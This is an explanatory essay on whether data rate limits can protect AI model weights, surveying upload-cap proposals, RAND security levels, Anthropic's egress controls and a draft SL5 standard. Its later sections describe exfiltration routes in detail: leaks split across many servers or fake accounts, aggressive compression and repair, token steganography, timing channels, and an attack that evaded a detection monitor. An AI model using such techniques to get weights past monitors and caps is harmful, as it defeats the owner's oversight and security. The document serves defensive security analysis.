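Published model weights provide a check on this figure. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, mostly at one byte each, and takes up about 0.7 terabytes. Both date from 2024, and leading private models may be larger. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 takes up terabytes.

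The table shows how long 1 terabyte would take to leave at various rates, with a 256-bit encryption key for comparison.

| Total rate out, bits per second | 1 terabyte of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 million years | 43 minutes |
| 1 | 250,000 years | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 2,500 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 10,000 | 25 years | 26 milliseconds |
| 1 million | 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
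| 3.1 million | 30 days | 0.08 milliseconds |
| 1 billion | 2.2 hours | 0.26 microseconds |

The weights are about 31 billion times as long as the key, so a limit that protects the weights can fail to protect the key. Stealing the weights within 30 days requires about 3.1 million bits per second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry.

The covert channels that researchers have built on modern hardware look less alarming by this measure. The NVLink channel between two graphics processors would take more than three and a half years to pass 1 terabyte, and Flush+Flush about 23 days. Both connect programs inside the same computer, so the receiving program still has to get the data out of the building. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that weights must leave a data centre either physically, for instance on a hard drive, or through its internet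 connection.

Rate limits help protect model weights because the weights are large, but they do little to protect smaller secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. A page of notes holds about 16,000 bits and would leak in less than two seconds at 10,000 bits per second.

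### From a size to a limit

The same arithmetic gives an acceptance test if the owner starts with the asset and solves for the rate. Let

*R* = (*S* × *f*) / (*T* × *m*).

- *S* is the size of the asset in bits.
- *f* is the smallest share of it whose loss the owner could not accept.
- *T* is the time the limit has to buy, in seconds.
- *m* is a safety margin, to cover traffic that nobody counted and mistakes in the other figures.

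*R* is then the highest total rate the owner can permit. The formula resembles Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, which also starts from a length and a time. The share *f* partly replaces their third quantity, accuracy, because a thief may accept an incomplete or degraded copy.

Suppose a developer has 1 terabyte of weights and expects the model to be worth stealing for 180 days. Its engineers believe that a copy compressed to a quarter of the full size would still be dangerous, so *f* is 0.25. They choose a margin of 10. Then

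*R* = (8 × 10^12 × 0.25) / (15,552,000 × 10) ≈ 12,900 bits per second.

At that rate, 25 gigabytes, or a fortieth of the file, can leave in 180 days. The limit is about 129 times the Orange Book's "high" mark. As with the Center's satellite images, such a generous rate makes sense only if the thief wants most of the data. A key would pass in 20 milliseconds, so it needs a separate limit.

The choice of *T* depends on whether the owner expects to detect a theft. If the engineers trust their monitoring to detect one within 30 days, they can set *T* to 30 days and permit about 77,000 bits per second. If they want the limit to hold even if a theft goes undetected, *T* has to cover the whole period in which the weights are worth stealing.

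### Whether honest traffic fits

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping the total amount of data that leaves a data centre, so that an attacker who had taken over every computer inside still could not get the model out. A developer who sells access to the model has to send out its answers, which count towards the cap, so Greenblatt asked how large this traffic is compared with the weights.

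Greenblatt argued that the cap might be practical. If customers used a developer's best model far more than the developer had trained it, the developer would do better to spend more on training. He therefore expected a leading model to handle at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens (pieces of text somewhat smaller than words) in its lifetime as it was trained on. By a common rule for efficient training, a model has one parameter for every 20 tokens of training data. He concluded that the number of tokens generated might be in the same range as the number of parameters, partly because a model reads many more tokens than it writes, and only the ones it writes have to be sent out.

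The estimate is loose, and he called this ratio the main source of uncertainty in the proposal. He also warned that it fails for models trained to be cheaper to run, which may generate far more text.

The other part of his proposal is compression. Text carries little information if the receiver could have predicted it, so a weaker model can take over much of the work:

1. An inner data centre holds the strong model. An outer one deals with customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate.
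2. The outer centre sends a customer's question in.
3. The strong model writes a reply. The inner centre encodes it using the weak model's predictions, and spends very few bits wherever the weak model would have chosen the same token.
4. The outer centre decodes the reply with its own copy of the weak model and sends it to the customer.

Greenblatt thought this could plausibly reduce each token to 0.1 bits. His colleague Fabien Roger tested the idea by training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, and got below 1 bit per token. Reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write answers that the small one can predict.

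These figures can be compared with the limit in the worked case. Based on a public remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Greenblatt guessed that GPT-4 might generate about 2 trillion tokens in six months. He also assumed that its weights would compress to about 1 terabyte.

| Bits per token | Traffic in six months | Compared with the 25 gigabytes permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (no compression) | 4 terabytes | 160 times |
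| 1 (roughly Roger's result) | 250 gigabytes | 10 times |
| 0.1 (Greenblatt's optimistic case) | 25 gigabytes | Equal |

With the compression that Roger achieved, the developer would have to give up its entire tenfold safety margin to serve its customers. The traffic would only just fit within the limit using the optimistic compression figure.

A larger model improves the ratio only if its weights grow faster than its traffic. Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that wrote a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would be a tenth the size of the weights, and at 1 bit per token they would be the same size.

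He gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing any theft short of physical intrusion, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without strong guarantees. He stressed that he was not a security expert and that better forecasts would need private information from the laboratories.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the part of the traffic that a thief could use. A compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies by choosing tokens that the model would seldom pick. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents two ways to estimate the likelihood that the claimed model honestly produced each token. These estimates give upper bounds on how much even a capable attacker could send out through normal replies. If the bound is low, the owner can apply the limit *R* to that amount instead of to all the traffic. The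 method does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. Rinberg, Annabelle Michael Carrell, Simon Henniger, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr also take up Greenblatt's idea in a later paper.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report gives developers and governments a common scale for the security of model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop. SL3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 should plausibly stop most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states.

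RAND noted that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent, and listed "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" as a measure for SL4. At SL5, developers would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use.

Some of the experts called rate limits an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. One reason may be that, by the calculation above, a strict cap is workable for a developer whose model produces little output compared with its size, but not for one that sells huge volumes of text from a small model.

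### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. Most of the company's more than 100 new security controls followed established practice, but Anthropic considered this one more unusual and experimental.

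The company gave no rate for the limit it had imposed or the one it was aiming for. It said only that it expected limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the system. The accompanying announcement from Anthropic adds that security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

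The limit is therefore meant to slow a theft until it can be detected, so *T* is the time needed for detection, the shorter of the two choices. To impose any limit, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which immediately helped it detect and respond to attacks. The company said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the controls were a step in that direction.

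Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 security to stop theft of model weights by states that target the company specifically, or by employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process those weights.

### The SL5 draft and later guidance

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has since published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for protecting models against operations with up to 1,000 people and a billion dollars. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

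The draft calls for "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Hardware must cap all data leaving an enclave, including data sent to the rest of the protected network. The owner sets the cap according to the size of the model and the expected attackers, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The cap has to work even if nobody detects the attempt, which requires the longer choice for *T*. Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where this is false, the owner needs other controls.

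They give no figure, and list the specific thresholds among their open questions.

Much of the advice concerns how to stay within the cap. Developers can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, strip out the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or send out only summaries of results. A powerful model could write an experiment plan inside the enclave, and weaker models outside could carry it out. Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

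Thiergart and colleagues based the draft on NIST's catalogue of controls and placed the cap under SC-7(10), which requires organisations to prevent data theft and to test their defences at intervals they choose. NIST suggests watching for unusual traffic volumes but sets no rate. The draft's own list of communications controls does not include SC-31, the control for covert channel analysis, although Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 also needs most controls from existing high-security baselines.

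In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for a restricted case, SL5 facilities that only run trained models, which RAND says organisations can build now with proven technology. These facilities would rely on strict partitioning and on data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. Because they would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

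Public policy has moved more slowly than the designs. Another RAND report, on how the US government might promote better security, notes that some developers have made voluntary commitments, but that competition raises doubts about relying on them. It also warns that very strict rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, personnel security and buildings, so that the United States could adopt SL5 if it became strategically important.

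### One cap in place of many limits

The Orange Book's guideline applied to each covert channel separately, whereas a cap on a weight enclave covers overt and covert traffic together. If a Trojan horse passes weights through a cache or a full table to an accomplice on the same network, the accomplice still has to send them through the capped exit. The cap works even if the owner never finds that channel, and a thief can't exceed it by combining several channels. Honeywell's limiter for Multics worked similarly, but only within each process.

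The count can still miss one covert channel, the timing of messages. Greenblatt said that the total must include whatever a thief sends this way. His compressed messages would hold about 100 bits each. If a thief could choose any of 1,024 moments to send each message, the choice would carry another 10 bits, making the true rate 10% higher than the measured one. Sending every message at a fixed time would close this channel, much as padding does in time protection.

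An inspector can also check a cap more easily than a covert channel analysis. Greenblatt suggested using cables that physically cannot exceed a certain data rate, and splitting the optical signal so that several independent devices can count the data. The inspector has to trust that every exit has a cap, instead of trusting, as the Orange Book's evaluators had to, that developers had found every channel.

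Delaying the error from a full table slowed only the few honest programs that met it, but a cap on all outgoing traffic restricts the product itself, so a commercial developer has a constant incentive to raise it. The cap also has to change with the size of the weights. If the developer in the worked case released a version of its model with weights of only 100 gigabytes, and kept the other assumptions, the permitted rate would fall from 12,900 to about 1,290 bits per second, even though the smaller, cheaper model would probably attract more customers.

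## Where a rate limit for model weights can fail

The case for protecting model weights with a rate limit rests on six premises:

1. The owner knows every way out and measures what passes through it.
2. The limit applies to the sum of all the ways out.
3. A thief needs the whole file, or most of it.
4. No short secret would serve the thief as well.
5. Honest traffic is small compared with the weights.
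6. Somebody notices the theft and stops it in the time that the limit buys.

A low enough limit makes theft impractical if all of these conditions hold. The tests below reuse the previous section's example, in which a developer has 1 terabyte of weights that are worth stealing for 180 days and allows about 12,900 bits per second to leave.

### Exits that nobody counts

A rate limit controls only the channels it is applied to. Someone who carries a 1-terabyte drive out of the building once in those 180 days moves data at an average of 514,000 bits per second, 40 times the limit, and no network device records it. There are many other routes. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls to address 31 kinds of attack on model weights that its researchers consider highly feasible, and those controls are designed to defend only against criminal groups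 and insiders.

With a rate cap, the owner doesn't have to search for covert channels inside the boundary, but the boundary must enclose every copy of the weights, including backups, and any machine from which an employee can reach them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot upload the weights through a developer's laptop, steal the hardware, or signal through timing, caches or power use. These assumptions are reasonable in a study of one exit route, but an owner has to make them true. The restricted SL5 facilities that RAND designed come closest to meeting them.

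### Ten thousand slow leaks

The Orange Book's mark for a "high" channel rate is 100 bits per second. If 10,000 servers each leak at that rate, the total is 1 million bits per second, enough to send 1 terabyte in 93 days. Each server that holds the weights can send a different part, and the thief can put the parts together outside. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe a fast version in which each of 10,000 servers leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which a connection of 1 billion bits per second can send in less than a second.

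To keep the cluster's 10,000 servers within a combined 12,900 bits per second, the developer would have to limit each one to about 1.3 bits per second. The Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second is therefore about right for each server, though it looks far too strict for a modern computer on its own.

The same problem arises at the receiving end if the owner limits each customer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider a thief who controls the servers and hides the weights in replies to many fake accounts. The number of days this takes is

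*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*).

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts, and *s* the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. The assumed values are a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, ten pages of text per account per day, up to 200,000 accounts, and a hidden share of up to a tenth. At the upper limits, each account receives 0.28 hidden bits per second, but all the accounts together receive about 56,000.

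A single cap avoids this, but a developer with several data centres has to divide it among them, because giving each the full 12,900 bits per second would repeat the Orange Book's mistake on a larger scale.

### How much of the file a thief needs

With those figures, a thief would need 6,000 days, or over 16 years, to take the uncompressed model. Compressing it to 1/32 of its size would shorten this to 188 days.

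Developers already store weights in fewer bits to make models cheaper to run, a practice called quantisation. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a thief can go further, because the compressed copy does not have to work until somebody has repaired it. Their method has three steps:

1. Split each layer's weights into small groups, and replace each group with the number of the closest entry in a shared codebook.
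2. Do the same with the remaining errors, up to four times, and store a scaling factor for each group.
3. After the theft, rebuild the weights from the codebooks and train the model briefly to recover what it lost.

The tests of the method used two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba and MMLU, an exam of four-option questions on which guessing scores about 25%. AQLM is a leading quantisation method for models that must run in compressed form.

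| Model and original score | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | Score after repair | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5% | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5% | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% | 34.0% |

Repairing the smaller model took about 0.01% as much text as its original training. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

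The larger model lost far more, 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight. It also had only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is unclear whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more repair. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a thief might compress Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160, to a tenth of a bit per weight. They base this on the average squared error in the weights and did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

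There is reason to doubt that model weights can be compressed to a tenth of a bit each with little error. If the weights were independent draws from a normal distribution, even the best possible code at that rate would leave 87% of their variance as error. Real weights have some structure, but they would need a great deal of it to be compressed that far accurately.

The worked case assumed that the 1-terabyte file could be compressed to a quarter of its size, or 2 bits per weight. Designing for 1.15 bits per weight would lower the limit from 12,900 to about 7,400 bits per second, and designing for 0.58 would lower it to about 3,700. If the claim about Llama-3-70B held for the developer's model, the limit would be about 640 bits per second. Developers can also train a model to resist compression, but Brown and colleagues found that this made compression only 3–10% harder.

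Some valuable files are small enough to steal quickly even under a rate limit. A company may take a public model and train an adapter for it, a small file of adjustments that holds everything private about the result. According to *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post by a researcher working on upload limits, an adapter may be only 10 to 200 megabytes. In the post's example, a team of about 20 people sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day in ordinary use. A cap at that level would let a thief take the adapter in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

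### Secrets that fit in a short message

A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key. Owners have good reasons to let such copies out. Under the SL5 draft, large files would move on encrypted physical media, and some customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the company OPAQUE's system for these customers. The encrypted weights sit on the customer's machines. Before a program there can use them, a key broker sends it a one-time challenge, and the machine's processor returns signed evidence of what is running. If the evidence meets the developer's conditions, the broker releases the key in a form that only that program can open. The developer can later withdraw access.

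Once the terabyte of weights has left the developer's network, a cap on that network no longer protects it. Security then depends on the customer's hardware. An attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can produce signatures that look the same as an authorised machine's. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. Withdrawing access would not stop a thief who had already copied the decryption key.

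Keeping the key in separate hardware that decrypts data but never reveals the key is a better defence than slowing the network. The owner still needs a limit on the total number of bits that could leak about the key, such as the 128 bits in 90 days worked out earlier.

Training methods are harder to protect than encryption keys. An owner can choose a new key before sending out the next encrypted copy, but cannot take back a technique that a rival has learned. If a page of notes would let a competitor build an equally good model, a thief does not need the weights, and a cap that delays theft of the weights by years protects only part of what makes them valuable.

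### Honest traffic as large as the weights

Traffic may be far heavier than the 4 terabytes in six months that Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, guessed for GPT-4. *Text compression can help secure model weights* puts OpenAI's output at about 1 terabyte a day, roughly the size of a leading model. A cap just high enough for that traffic would let an attacker copy out the weights in about a day.

Greenblatt's answer was to compress the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much it can be compressed. For lossless compression, they used his idea of encoding text with a weaker model's predictions, but specialised that model for each subject. They also asked the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before they encoded it.

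In their most extreme method, a small model outside the rate-limited system drafts an answer, then asks the large model inside it ten yes-or-no questions about the draft. The large model can work out what the questions will be, so only its ten answers have to leave the system, at one bit each.

The table applies their results to 1 terabyte of text a day for 180 days. The worked case permits 25 gigabytes in that time.

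| Method | Size compared with the original text | Traffic in 180 days | Compared with 25 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 180 terabytes | 7,200 times |
| Lossless, with specialised models | 0.09 | 16 terabytes | 650 times |
| Brief rewrite, then encoding | 0.03 | 5.4 terabytes | 220 times |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 110 to 720 gigabytes | 4 to 29 times |

Even the ten-answer method would not fit, and it does not yet work reliably. Among problems that the small model got wrong and a larger one got right, the method recovered 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the small model reconsidering the problems. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model recovered 10.8% when it answered its own questions and 6.9% when the large model answered them.

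The alternative mentioned earlier is to limit only what a thief could add to the text. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a number called the seed, so a trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token should have come next. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that small numerical differences between runs made more than one token possible in only about 2% of cases. If the server accepts only tokens that such differences could explain, each position can carry at most log₂(n) hidden bits, where n is the number of acceptable tokens at that position.

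On one model with 30 billion parameters, the checker cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that, with 1 terabyte of traffic a day, this would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. Without such a checker, *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports hiding between 2 and 6 bits in each token.

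The estimate of 200 days is for a thief who sends the weights uncompressed. If a copy at 1.15 bits per weight were good enough, the time would fall to about 29 days. The method also needs a checking server and logs that the thief cannot alter, even though the thief controls the servers that produce the text.

Pictures, sound and video can carry much more data than text. In the example of 200,000 accounts, a compressed copy of the weights takes 188 days to leave through text alone, less than 4 days if each account also receives one image a day, and about four and a half hours if half an hour of speech is added. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and producing everything else on other machines.

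Customers can also train their own model on the answers they buy. These answers are the original model's normal output, so the checker finds nothing wrong, and a rate limit low enough to prevent the copying would end the service. Brown and colleagues note that such copies typically perform much worse than the original, but a rival may still find them useful.

### Noticing in time

Brown and colleagues assume that the owner has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day. At that rate, a thief who needs 6,000 days succeeds about once in 400 attempts, but one who needs 188 days succeeds 83% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a thief within the 180 days of the worked case, the owner would need a daily detection chance of about 1.7%. The model does not account for a thief being easier to spot when using more of the cap. A thief who used all of it, for example, would crowd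 out paying customers, and somebody would soon investigate why the service had stopped.

Thieves who hide data in ordinary replies do not cause such disruption, so the owner has to look for small anomalies across many replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that reruns each reply on a trusted server. The monitor keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and rises when replies contain unexpected tokens more often than honest ones do. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If the prompts and software stay the same as during calibration, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

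They tested it on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each attack:

- An attacker who did not know the seed hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. The monitor caught every stream, typically after 6 to 14 replies.
- An attacker who knew the seed changed a token only where the two leading candidates were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every stream at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 replies.
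- On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same kind of attacker hid 0.030 bits per token without being caught once. Honest runs of this model also produce more unexpected tokens, which gives the attacker cover.

The replies in the last case averaged about 280 tokens, so each carried about 8.5 hidden bits. A 256-bit key would leak in about 30 replies, well before the end of the test. A terabyte would need nearly a trillion replies, or about 260 trillion tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that rates this low could slow the theft of weights enough but do not protect small secrets.

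Theft at the rate the monitor missed may still be quick at the largest providers. A commenter on the compression post estimated that Google's models generated about 100 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025. With that much output, a thief who controlled every server could send a terabyte in under three months at that rate.

Someone also has to act on an alarm. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest slowing the suspected accounts, isolating the machines that produced the replies and having people review the evidence. If nobody does this in time, a watermark in the weights can help trace the theft, though it can't recover the weights. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer, enough to record where and when that copy was in use, and could still read it after further training. They did not test whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

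Setting the limit for the weights' whole useful life, as in the worked case, makes the sixth premise unnecessary, but the lower cap leaves less room for legitimate traffic.

### Which test suits which asset

The premises fail for different assets, and the appropriate test depends on which one fails.

| Premise | Where it can hold | Where it fails | What to use there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner knows every exit | Weights kept in a closed facility | Weights also on laptops, in backups or at customers' sites | Neither test until the owner has removed or secured the other copies |
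| The limit covers the sum | Weights behind one shared cap | Clusters with a limit for each server or account | A rate limit on the total |
| The thief needs most of the file | Very large models | Adapters and small models | The small message criterion, with a length in megabytes |
| No short secret will do | Weights with no encrypted copy outside | Keys to outside copies; training methods | The small message criterion |
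| Honest traffic is small | Models with few users | Popular services | A rate limit on what a thief could add to the replies |
| Somebody acts in time | Closely monitored servers | Slow leaks hidden in ordinary replies | A rate limit set for the weights' whole useful life |

Two other assets need neither test. The first is an encrypted copy of the weights, which can safely leave at any speed as long as its key stays secret, so the owner should apply the small message criterion to the key. The second is the set of abilities that customers can copy by training on a model's answers. These leave through the service, so the owner can protect them only by deciding who may use the model and how much.
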